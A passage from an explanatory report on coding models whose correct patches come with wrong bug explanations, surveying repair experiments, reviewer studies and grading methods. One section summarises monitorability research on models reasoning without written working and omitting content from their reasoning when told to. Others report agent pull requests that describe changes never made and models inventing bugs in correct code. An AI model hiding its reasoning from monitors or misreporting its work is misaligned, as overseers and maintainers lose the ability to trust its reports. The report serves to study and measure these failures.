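Tests can also be too strict, which makes the 12 unsolved tasks harder to interpret. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the tasks, and in 35.5 per cent the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. Tasks that no agent solves are especially likely to have such flaws, so some of the fixes at the "wrong" level may have been valid even though they failed the tests.

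### What the log leaves out

The software around a model records its actions, so a reader can be fairly sure that an agent opened a certain file or ran a certain test. The model writes the reasoning between those actions and may leave out what led to the patch. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described this problem in earlier models, and it has since become harder to deal with.

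The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

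One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

Mathematics problems are only an analogy for bugs, but they suggest that a model like GPT-6 Astra might diagnose some bugs of the kind used in the DBGBench experiment without writing anything about them. Participants in that experiment took very roughly 20 to 25 minutes to diagnose a bug. In each of the 19 short, unchecked runs in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, the model may have worked out the cause silently, remembered the fix or guessed, and the log could look the same in all three cases.

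The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

GPT-5.2's remark about `edit_only` is good evidence that it was drawing on memory, but the lack of such a remark would have been weak evidence that it wasn't. Studies that collect claims from a model's working text, such as *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, also miss any false belief that the model never writes down.

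The log of a model's actions is more useful for checking whether an explanation is grounded in what the model did. If the explanation includes a claim that the model confirmed the cause by running the old code on a second input, a reader can check the log for that run.

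## Experiments that change the diagnosis or the program

The log of a run can't show whether a different diagnosis would have led to a different patch. To find out, researchers have to change the diagnosis a model receives or the program it has to repair. Their experiments show that accurate information about a failure helps models fix the bug, but models also fix many bugs without that information.

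These experiments give some idea of how often a model can repair a bug when its diagnosis is wrong, but none of them measures how many correct patches come with wrong explanations.

### Supplying better information

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own feedback on its failed programs with feedback from human programmers, and more of the repairs succeeded. A larger experiment has since found a similar effect with newer models and no human help.

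For that experiment, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST. It compares failing runs of a program with passing ones and produces a *cause chain*, a short list of the differences on the way to the failure. It needs a test that reproduces the failure, but no language model. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the failing tests, and passing tests that use some of the same code. It records details such as which conditions were true, how values compared and which functions called which others.
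2. It merges the runs into one tree of function calls, so that it can compare them at the same point in the program.
3. At each point that both failing and passing runs reach, it picks the detail that best separates them. It also notes any call that only failing runs make.
4. It discards weak differences, keeps at most ten of the rest and lists them in the order in which they occur.

FORECAST measures how well a detail separates the runs with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

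MCC = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √[(*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*)]

Here *tp* and *fn* are the numbers of failing observations with and without the detail, and *fp* and *tn* are the corresponding numbers for passing observations. The score is 1 if the detail appears in every failing observation and no passing one. If it appears in one of two failing observations and none of three passing ones, the score is 3/√24, or about 0.61, just above the usual cutoff of 0.6.

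The paper's example is a small calculator whose subtraction code adds, so 2 − 3 gives 5. The cause chain includes a call from the multiplication code to the subtraction code, which didn't happen in any passing run. But the chain doesn't include the faulty line. A passing test, 1 − 0, also runs that line, and adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it.

A cause chain is therefore an incomplete diagnosis. Its observations about the failing run are true, but FORECAST doesn't check that each one causes the next, and the agent still has to find the defect.

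Smytzek and colleagues tested the chains on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues that overlaps with SWE-bench Verified. Five agents attempted every task with and without a cause chain at the end of the issue text. With the chain, the share of attempts that passed rose from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2 to 56.1 per cent for Qwen3.5, an open model. All five agents improved with both models.

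The chains come from the developers' tests, which also decide whether a patch passes. Three of the five agents never see those tests, so the chains could have helped them just by revealing what the tests check. That can't be the whole reason, because RepairAgent, which already runs the tests, gained the most, rising from 44.3 to 89.3 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also varied what they added to the issue text for two of the agents, both using Qwen3.5. The table shows how many of the 300 tasks each agent solved. The first two rows are averages of three runs:

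| Added to the issue text | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| Cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| Same observations in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations from the chain | 125 | 66 |
| Cause chain of a different issue | 119 | 54 |
| Output of the failing tests | 150 | Not tested |
| Cause chain and test output | 234 | Not tested |

Mini-SWE-agent normally doesn't see the failing tests. Giving it their output provided only 40 per cent of the benefit of giving it the cause chain. The locations in the chain helped very little on their own. Most of the benefit came from the conditions, values and order of events, which are closer to an explanation of the mechanism.

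The chains also helped when they didn't point to the code the developers changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the pass rate rose by 23.7 percentage points when the chain named a file from the developer patch and by 20.7 points when it didn't. The agent evidently benefited from knowing how the failing run differed, even when it had to find the defect elsewhere.

Most of the additional passing patches seem to be correct. One of the researchers compared samples of patches with the developers' own. Among patches for tasks that an agent had solved only with a cause chain, the researcher judged that 19 of 20 from one agent and 21 of 24 from another behaved as the developers intended. The researcher knew which patches came from runs with a chain, and this could have influenced the judgements.

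Putting the chain of a different issue in the prompt did no measurable harm. With this irrelevant diagnosis, mini-SWE-agent still solved 40 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with no diagnosis. The agent may have noticed that the chain didn't fit and ignored it, so the result doesn't show how often a model succeeds when it believes a wrong diagnosis. A false diagnosis of the right part of the program would be harder to dismiss, but Smytzek and colleagues didn't test one.

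They also didn't grade the agents' explanations, so it isn't clear whether the chains made the explanations more accurate. Both models ran without extended reasoning, and stronger models may gain less because they can work out more of this information themselves.

### Explanations of varying quality

Unlike a cause chain, which contains only true observations, a model's own explanation may be false. Porbeck and colleagues studied how repair success varied with the quality of such explanations. They translated 12 Defects4J bugs from Java to Python to make the models less likely to reproduce memorized fixes. They then assembled eight pieces of information about each bug, including the code, the failing test, the error message and excerpts chosen by program analysis.

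Each model wrote explanations from 93 different selections of this information. The same model then rated every explanation and attempted a repair with the explanation in its prompt. The table shows how often the repairs passed when the explanations drew on three pieces of information:

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
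| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

More than a third of the repairs that followed explanations in the lowest-rated quarter still passed. These repairs made up 19 per cent of all passing repairs for Grok and 17 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

By Bayes' rule, the table also implies that a passing repair multiplies the odds that its explanation came from the highest-rated quarter rather than the lowest by 2.6 for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Grok and 1.6 for GPT-5-mini. These factors are close to the 1.9 calculated earlier from the tests that Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write, so a passing repair is again fairly weak evidence about the explanation.

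An accurate explanation can get a low rating, because the rating also covers readability and brevity. GPT-5-mini's explanations averaged about 1.4 points out of six when it had all eight pieces of information. But when 12 people judged a sample of explanations it had written from the same information, they found that it had identified the problem correctly in 91 per cent of their judgements. Some of the low-rated explanations that accompanied repairs may therefore have been accurate.

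Porbeck and colleagues counted a repair as passing if it passed the one test that had originally failed. They didn't rerun the rest of each project's tests, so some of the passing repairs may have broken something else.

In DeepSeek's results, 34.1 per cent of repairs passed with the lowest-rated explanations and 50.0 per cent without any. This gap may reflect harder bugs rather than harm from bad explanations. The researchers controlled which information each model received but not the quality of its explanation, and a hard bug is likely to produce both a poor explanation and a failed repair. The lowest-rated quarter may consist mostly of hard bugs, while the attempts without an explanation cover all 12 bugs equally.

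Comparing all the attempts that had an explanation with those that had none avoids this problem. With an explanation, GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 30.6 to 51.2 per cent and Grok's from 41.7 to 49.9 per cent. DeepSeek's stayed at 50.0 per cent when its explanations drew on two pieces of information. Each model made only 36 attempts without an explanation, so Grok's gain could be chance. Explanations clearly helped GPT-5-mini, but on average they did little or nothing for the other two models.

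### Pointing to the wrong line

A more direct way to test the effect of a wrong diagnosis is to supply one. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real security vulnerabilities, includes such a test for its three best models. They repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities when the prompt didn't include the faulty line's location, 54.3 when it included the correct location, and 42.7 when it included an imprecise one.

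The models therefore produced only about 8 per cent fewer repairs when given misleading information about the location. They may have ignored the line they were given, or recognised the vulnerability and remembered its fix. The totals don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Camporese and Massacci designed an experiment to distinguish memorised fixes from other correct repairs. They plan to mark a line two, four or eight lines above or below the real flaw and compare how many repairs succeed. If a model has memorised the fix, they expect it to ignore the mark, so the distance shouldn't matter. In one case that fits this prediction, GPT-3.5 produced a correct repair when they had marked a line containing only a curly bracket.

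But a model that reads the code carefully could also ignore the mark. The function in that example is nine lines long, and a model could find the unchecked conversion without having seen the fix. Their plan also includes a better test, which uses versions of the code with changed names or structure and no published fix. A model that depends on memory should do worse on those than on the original, while one that reads the code should do about as well.

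They also marked the line `return retval;`, two lines below the flaw. This time GPT-3.5 described the function as unsafe because it returned a reference to an internal array, and its patch was wrong. It may have followed this marking because a return statement is a more plausible place for a flaw than a lone bracket. If so, believable wrong diagnoses would do more damage than the cause chains of unrelated issues did.

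The paper is a plan, and these examples are its only results. If Camporese and Massacci carry it out, two people will check a sample of the patches that pass the tests and also mark whether the model's reasoning was right. That would measure how often correct patches come with wrong explanations, at least for security flaws in Java.

### Looking for bugs in correct code

When the wrong line is marked, the program still has a real bug, but any explanation of a bug in a correct program is invented. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) tested what models do with correct programs. They used 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some not. They asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to fix any bugs, then gave each model its own output to check again.

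In one setting, the model had to name the most important bug and change only the code involved, or reply that there were no bugs. In the other, it rewrote the whole file without an explanation. The table shows how often a single round of changes turned a correct program into an incorrect one, in runs that began with correct code, and how often it did the reverse in runs that began with incorrect code:

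| Model and type of edit | Broke a correct program | Repaired an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one bug at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen, one bug at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

When a model broke a correct program while fixing a bug it had named, it had almost certainly invented that bug. By this measure, Gemini invented a bug in at least 29 per cent of the rounds in which it checked a correct program one bug at a time, and Qwen in at least 42 per cent. The real rates are probably higher, because a model can also "fix" an invented bug without breaking the program. The result is a working program with a false explanation, much like a correct patch with a wrong explanation, but Wang-Lin and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

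Some runs never settled on one version of the code. In one, Gemini diagnosed an error in how a program calculated the length of a piece of text and changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`. In the next round, it changed the line back. Both times, its explanation described a fault in the new formula instead of the one it replaced.

In some other cycles, the program alternated between correct and incorrect, so every second change correctly repaired a bug that the model had introduced one round earlier. A reviewer who saw only that change would see a successful repair and would not know that the model undid it in the next round.

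The researchers also altered Qwen's judgement by changing its internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity on programs it confidently called buggy and its activity on programs it confidently called correct, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. When they subtracted enough of it, Qwen stopped changing programs, even those with real bugs.

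Adding the difference made Qwen report a bug in a program that only prints "Hello, World!". Without it, Qwen's answer was that the program was correct. With it, the answer was that the program was correct and also contained a bug, because it used "a deprecated namespace". The researchers had pushed the model towards a verdict, and it generated a cause to fit. This shows that a stated cause can come from the verdict instead of the code, though one example from a small model doesn't show that this is common.

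The set-up made invented bugs more likely than they would be in ordinary repair, because the models were given no description of what the programs were supposed to do, no test results and no earlier versions. Stronger models might also make fewer of these mistakes. Most repair tasks involve a real bug, so the model is more likely to misstate its cause than to invent a bug in correct code.

### Rewriting the code around the bug

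Researchers can also keep the bug and change how the program looks. In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (2025), researchers put faults into real Java and Python programs and asked models to locate them. When a model succeeded, they rewrote the program without changing what it did and asked again. Renaming `rest` in `last_page` would be such a change, since a zero remainder causes the same failure whatever the variable is called.

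A later version of the study, *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, covers ten models and 750,013 tasks. After the rewriting, the models failed to locate the same fault in 78 per cent of cases. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, because a model can miss a fault it found earlier even if nothing has changed. But a drop this large suggests many of the original answers depended on how the code looked. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they renamed variables in programs with security flaws.

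These models only had to locate the fault, so the result isn't direct evidence about patches. But it suggests that a model can name the right line without understanding how that line causes the failure. If asked to explain the mechanism, the model may have to guess.

Without an explanation, the three models repaired 72 to 78 per cent of the original Java bugs that Porbeck and colleagues translated, but only 31 to 50 per cent of the Python versions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers judged the Java repairs by reading them and the Python repairs by running a test. The translation may also have made some bugs harder to repair, but the models' memory of the originals probably accounts for part of the gap.

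## What a wrong explanation does to the people who read it

Readers have little reason to doubt the explanation that comes with a working patch. Experiments disagree about whether explanations help programmers judge code. Outside programming, people who received right answers with wrong reasons did worse, both at the time and afterwards. None of this evidence measures or bounds how often correct patches come with wrong explanations.

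### Explanations from AutoSD

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, tested whether explanations help people review patches. They first released the work in 2023 and used the ChatGPT of that time, so its repair results are now history. Their system, AutoSD, makes the model follow the steps that Zeller recommends to programmers:

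1. The model proposes a hypothesis about the bug, predicts what should happen if it is true, and writes an experiment. This is either a debugger command that stops the program and prints a value, or a small edit followed by the failing test.
2. AutoSD runs the experiment and gives the model the real result.
3. The model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
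4. These steps repeat up to three times, or until the model declares the debugging done. AutoSD then removes the rejected hypotheses and asks for a patch.

The explanation is the record of these steps. When the model had to imagine the results of its experiments, it produced a passing patch in 63 per cent of its attempts, down from 73 per cent.

Fourteen students and six professional developers then reviewed AutoSD's patches. The researchers chose 12 patches that passed the originally failing test, half for real bugs and half for bugs planted in short programs. Eight of the 12 were correct. Each person judged six patches, three of them with an explanation.

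People took about as long to judge patches with explanations as without. With explanations, they were more accurate on five of the six real bugs and two of the six planted ones, and less accurate on one of each. About five people judged each patch with an explanation and five without, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for a patch by about 20 percentage points. Over all 12 patches, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

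The patch for the sixth real bug was correct, but the explanation made people more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. Kang and colleagues don't report whether that explanation was wrong. On the planted bug where accuracy fell, the people who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

At least one explanation in the experiment was bad. For one of the real bugs, the model guessed that the program added items in the wrong order, but the line it tried to inspect never ran, and it then attributed the failure to the test. The patch was incorrect and had little to do with the explanation. People who saw the explanation judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't.

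A bad explanation can help a reviewer by casting doubt on a bad patch, but the same doubt about a correct patch would be a mistake. AutoSD's readers saw rejected hypotheses marked in red, a warning that most readers don't get. A model usually presents a wrong explanation as confidently as a right one.

### When the code may be wrong

A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. Here each condition concerned the function's result, and the programmers had to decide whether it was right for every valid input.

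Participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Adding a comment that explained the assertion in English didn't significantly improve their accuracy, even when the comment was exactly right.

Explanations may also affect how much people trust a model without improving their judgement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real code changes with advice from GPT-4o. Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 when people saw only the model's recommendation, 3.77 when they also saw its reasons, and 3.99 when they saw its reasons and detailed notes on particular lines. Only the difference between the first and last figures was statistically significant.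 People agreed with the model most often, 89 per cent of the time, when they saw reasons without the detailed notes. The researchers didn't vary whether the explanations were true, so the results don't show whether people trust the model as much when its explanations are false.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study outside programming, compared how people responded to right and wrong advice. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time when it came with an explanation and 40.0 per cent of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

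### When only the explanation is wrong

In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, some programmers saw a correct assertion with a wrong comment, which is close to a correct patch with a wrong explanation. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its correct assertion checks that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. One false comment added that each element must appear exactly once in both lists.

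Kaufman and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly only when comments left out part of what the assertion checks, and only in comparison with exact comments. Programmers judged 54.3 per cent of assertions correctly with these incomplete comments and 62.7 per cent with no comment, but that difference was not statistically significant. They were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none. The incomplete comments contained no false claims, so the experiment gives better evidence of harm from omissions than from errors.

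The study could have missed a moderate effect of false comments, because each combination of assertion and comment received only about 70 judgements. Participants also weren't asked whether the comments were true, so the results can't show how many people noticed the false ones.

Two experiments outside programming come closer to isolating the effect of wrong reasons for right answers. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with answers and reasons from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with misleading reasons. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly discarded the word "flowers" but gave the reason that the other words were colours. The correct reason was that they were all names of flowers.

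The students solved fewer puzzles correctly when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students hadn't noticed the problem. But the students must have rejected some right answers, so some may have noticed that the explanations didn't fit. The puzzles also differed between the two groups, and those with misleading explanations may have been harder.

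Some people who are given a correct decision with a flawed explanation keep the decision and try to make sense of the explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most participants did this.

A wrong explanation could do lasting damage to the people who read it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, some received only an AI system's answer, and others also received a correct or incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations of correct answers made people worse at the task, and these people were still worse when they later had to do it alone. They had learned faulty rules for telling the styles apart.

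### Pull requests that misdescribe the change

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change with a description for the project's maintainers to review. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Its scoring program checked whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned matched the kinds that had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

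The program flagged 406 descriptions (1.7 per cent) as poor matches, including 113 of the 5,319 descriptions of bug fixes (2.1 per cent). When the researchers checked it against 600 descriptions they had labelled by hand, about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed 45 per cent of the clear mismatches. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher.

The researchers also sorted 432 partial and clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4 per cent of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. For bug fixes, the share was 53.5 per cent.

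Maintainers accepted far fewer of the flagged pull requests:

| Pull requests | Accepted, not flagged | Accepted, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| Bug fixes | 73.6% | 17.7% |
| All except GitHub Copilot's | 82.5% | 62.2% |

The last row, calculated from the figures for each agent, shows that much of the overall gap comes from Copilot. It submitted 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4 per cent of those 234. Maintainers may also have rejected many flagged pull requests because the promised change was missing, whatever they thought of the description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all.

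*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their changes, but a description can match the change and still give the wrong cause of the bug. The even-length explanation of the pagination bug correctly names the line that the patch changes, so comparing it with the patch wouldn't reveal the error.

Maintainers who know a project well can sometimes catch a wrong diagnosis. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request to the messaging program Mattermost that was technically correct but didn't address what was slowing the program down. The maintainers closed it. They would have had less reason to object if the patch had fixed the slowdown and only its explanation had been wrong.

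### The costs of a false cause

A false cause can do harm after the patch is in place, if someone relies on it for other work. The evidence for these costs is uneven:

| Possible cost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects a correct patch | Measured only by analogy, in logic puzzles |
| The same defect stays elsewhere in the code | Inferred |
| A new test checks the wrong condition | Inferred, with related measurements |
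| Comments and incident records mislead later readers | Inferred, with one measurement of how often an agent's prose is false |
| A student learns a false rule | Measured in architecture, inferred for programming |

The `find` bug shows how a wrong explanation could let the same defect survive elsewhere in the program. A programmer who believed that `get_relative_timestamp` moves the pointer would check other code that calls that function. But `get_comp_type` is the function that moves the pointer, so the programmer could miss another place where the program calls `get_comp_type` twice.

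Programmers often add a regression test after fixing a bug, to catch it if it comes back. Someone who accepted the even-length explanation might test eight items in pages of three. The old code handles that list correctly, so the test would pass even if a later change restored the bug.

*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) provides related evidence from a system that turns a model's explanation of a bug into a test. These tests accepted 140 patches that the researchers didn't count as correct. In 53 of those cases, the test checked only for the exception, or error, that had stopped the program, so any patch that removed it would pass. These explanations may have been true but incomplete, and a test built from an incomplete explanation can miss whatever the explanation left out.

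False statements can also end up in a project's documentation. In *SaltBench* (2026), an agent had to explain its own code, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Language models reviewed the text and judged 39 of 915 sentences (4.3 per cent) to be false. The errors were in the separate explanation, and the models confirmed none in the code comments.

A model that reads the code later may rely on a false comment as readily as a person would, as the judge model did in the cache example from Hu and colleagues. Similarly, an incident record that names the wrong trigger could lead a team to set up an alarm for a condition that had nothing to do with the failure.

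Students may be especially vulnerable because they read explanations to learn general rules. Such errors may be rare on simple exercises, where GPT-4o explained the known bug accurately in nearly all its feedback. But a student who believed the even-length explanation would learn to be wary of lists with an even number of items and might never learn to check for a zero remainder.

### When the error costs nothing

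Many wrong explanations of correct patches probably do no harm. If a model correctly repairs a script that a programmer needs for one afternoon, and nobody reads the explanation again, the script works just as well as it would with a true explanation. Even in a long-lived project, an explanation that names the wrong line may matter little once the patch has replaced the faulty code.

A wrong explanation can do more harm when people reuse it, so not every error is equally serious. But it is hard to know in advance which explanations people will reuse. The Debugging Book advises recording the diagnosis with the fix, which makes reuse more likely, and a coding agent may rely on its own earlier explanation when it starts the next task. A wrong explanation can also do harm before anyone reuses it, if it leads a reviewer to reject a good patch.

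### An experiment on correct patches with wrong explanations

None of these experiments gives programmers a correct patch with a wrong explanation and then tests what they believe about the bug. A suitable experiment would use several real bugs, each with a correct and an incorrect patch. Participants would see each bug only once, with one of its patches and an accurate explanation, a wrong one or none. The wrong explanations should come from real models and be about as long and confident as the accurate ones.

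Asking only whether people accept the patch wouldn't be enough. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with wrong explanations measured how well people performed with an AI system's help, so the results could reflect changes in trust instead of understanding. After judging the patch, participants should therefore:

- say whether each claim in the explanation is true
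- predict what the old program does with new inputs, such as nine items in pages of three
- write a regression test, which the researchers would run on the old program to see whether it fails
- look for a second copy of the defect elsewhere in the code.

The experiment would have to be much larger than AutoSD's, which collected 60 judgements with explanations and 60 without. Suppose that 70 per cent of people predict the old program's behaviour correctly after an accurate explanation, and 55 per cent after a wrong one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 160 people making one prediction each:

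*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

If each person makes several predictions, the researchers need fewer people but more predictions in total, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

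## How to score the patch and the explanation separately

To find out how often correct patches come with wrong explanations, an evaluator has to grade the patch and the explanation in each submission and record the two grades together. Researchers have routine ways to grade patches, but explanations are harder to grade because graders agree less about them, and because a grader who knows that a patch works may be too generous to its explanation.

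### A grading procedure

The evaluator needs bugs with developer patches, old programs that graders can run, and a reference diagnosis of each bug that someone has checked against the program. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the explanation before testing the patch.
2. Split the explanation into claims about the location, the trigger, the mechanism and why the change works.
3. Have graders judge the claims about location, trigger and mechanism without showing them the model's patch or any test results.
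4. Show the graders the patch, still without test results, and have them judge the claim about why the change works.
5. Have other people judge the patch without showing them the explanation. They run the tests, then compare the patch's behaviour with the developer patch.
6. Pair the grades for each bug and count the four outcomes.

Saving the explanation before the tests run stops the model from rewriting it to suit the results. AutoSD similarly makes the model write down a prediction before each experiment. If a repair system tries again after a failed test, the evaluator should save an explanation with every patch and grade the pair the system finally submits. Coding agents usually run their own tests, so the evaluator can only save their explanations before running the hidden tests.

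Graders shouldn't see the patch at first, because a working patch makes its explanation look better. They also shouldn't know which model wrote the explanation, especially if the graders are language models. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judge models favoured answers labelled as human-written over answers labelled as model-written, but didn't mention the label when explaining their choices. A label such as "passed all tests" could easily have a similar effect. Some explanations reveal the patch by describing the new code, so the evaluator should withhold those sentences until the fourth step.

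The reference diagnosis helps graders understand the bug, but an explanation doesn't have to match it. A bug like the one in `find` can have several true explanations. A useful rule is that graders may mark a claim false only if they can point to something in the program that contradicts it.

A reference that is too specific can lead a judge to reject patches that may be correct. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. It rejected about 61 per cent of the 219 for breaking a specific requirement in its grading instructions, and only about 27 per cent for failing to address the root cause. Some of the patches that broke a requirement may have fixed the bug in a way that the instructions ruled out.

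### False, missing and unsettled claims

Each claim should get one of four verdicts: true, false, missing or unsettled. "Unsettled" is for claims that graders can't check with the material they have, such as a statement about how some other program behaves. Here is how a grader might mark the invented explanation of the `find` bug, which blamed `get_relative_timestamp` for moving the pointer:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
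|---|---|---|
| What triggers the bug | Missing | The explanation doesn't mention which requests fail |
| `get_comp_type` checks `timearg` after the sign is gone | True | The second call to `get_comp_type` sees only `2` |
| `get_relative_timestamp` moves `timearg` past the sign | False | `timearg` is already at `2` just before this function runs |
| The new argument leaves `timearg` where it was | False | The first call to `get_comp_type` has still moved it |

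An explanation counts as inaccurate if any of its claims about the bug is false. If it has no false claims but leaves out the bug's location, trigger or mechanism, it counts as accurate but incomplete. The evaluator should report the share of incomplete explanations separately, because otherwise a model could get a perfect accuracy score by writing almost nothing. Correct advice unrelated to the bug, such as a faster way to write a loop, shouldn't affect the grade.

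The study of quantum programs similarly graded the bug's position, its cause and the code change separately. Separate grades also let later researchers apply a stricter or looser standard without regrading everything.

### Human graders

Human graders are still the best choice for deciding whether an explanation is true, but they are slow. The annotators in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* took an average of 183 seconds per label, so two graders each labeling the same 200 explanations would need about 20 hours in total. Grading each claim separately would take longer, since those annotators gave each explanation a single overall label.

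Writing the reference diagnoses could take even longer. If each took 20 to 25 minutes, roughly the time participants in the DBGBench experiment spent diagnosing a bug, 200 diagnoses would take 67 to 83 hours. Access to the developer's patch should make the work faster, and evaluators can reuse the diagnoses for every model they test.

Graders will probably also disagree more about explanations than about patches. Cai and colleagues had two programmers classify the mistakes in 812 sampled repairs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for mistakes in patches and 0.49 for mistakes in the models' predictions and new tests, which the researchers used as signs of how well the models understood the bug. The programmers were naming types of mistake rather than judging prose, so agreement on explanations could be higher or lower. Two people should grade each explanation independently, with a third to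 help settle disagreements.

### Judge models

A judge model can grade thousands of explanations quickly, but its grades are useful only if the evaluator knows how often they are wrong. Porbeck and colleagues compared judge models with people as part of their study of explanations and repair. They scored explanations on six pass-or-fail criteria, two of which they calculated by formula. The table shows how three judge models did on average:

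| Criterion | Pass requires | Agreement with people | Passes from people | Passes from judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | A reading level no higher than 12th grade | Calculated | – | – |
| Problem identification | Naming the right problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Causal chain | A clear account of how the failure arises | 74.3% | 78.1% | 93.4% |
| Actionability | Concrete next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
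| References to the code | At least two line numbers or function names | Calculated | – | – |
| Brevity | No unnecessary length | 57.9% | 58.3% | 90.3% |

Only problem identification and the causal chain directly concern accuracy. Counting references to the code doesn't show whether they are right. The false explanation of the `find` bug would pass on this criterion because it names two functions.

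The agreement figures look good largely because the people passed most of the explanations. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with them 91.0 per cent of the time on problem identification and 78.1 per cent on the causal chain, more often than the three models did on average. Kappa is about 0.1 for problem identification and roughly zero for the causal chain.

The sample was also too easy. Twelve people graded each of 24 explanations by GPT-5-mini, which covered eight bugs. The published figures imply that every explanation got a pass from at least half of its graders on both problem identification and the causal chain. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the judges would recognise an explanation that most people considered wrong.

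Each judge graded every explanation 12 times, and two of the judges gave the same verdict on problem identification all 12 times for about 92 per cent of the explanations. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

A better validation set would include many explanations that people have already found to be false, preferably ones that came with correct patches. If there are too few, the evaluator can plant errors in true explanations, for example by changing "a list that fills its last page" to "a list with an even number of items". Hu and colleagues tested VERA's checks with planted errors and also found that judge models missed most of the flaws VERA reported. Changing the judges' instructions changed 57 to 76 per cent of their verdicts on whether an explanation contained an error. An evaluator should therefore settle the instructions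 before validating a judge, and validate the judge again if the instructions change.

### Checking an explanation by running the program

Evaluators can check some claims by running code. Cai and colleagues asked models to predict which existing tests would fail and which lines those tests would run, and to write new tests. The models named exactly the right failing tests for only 23.0 to 40.9 per cent of bugs. Of the 185 faulty new tests the researchers examined by hand, 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug.

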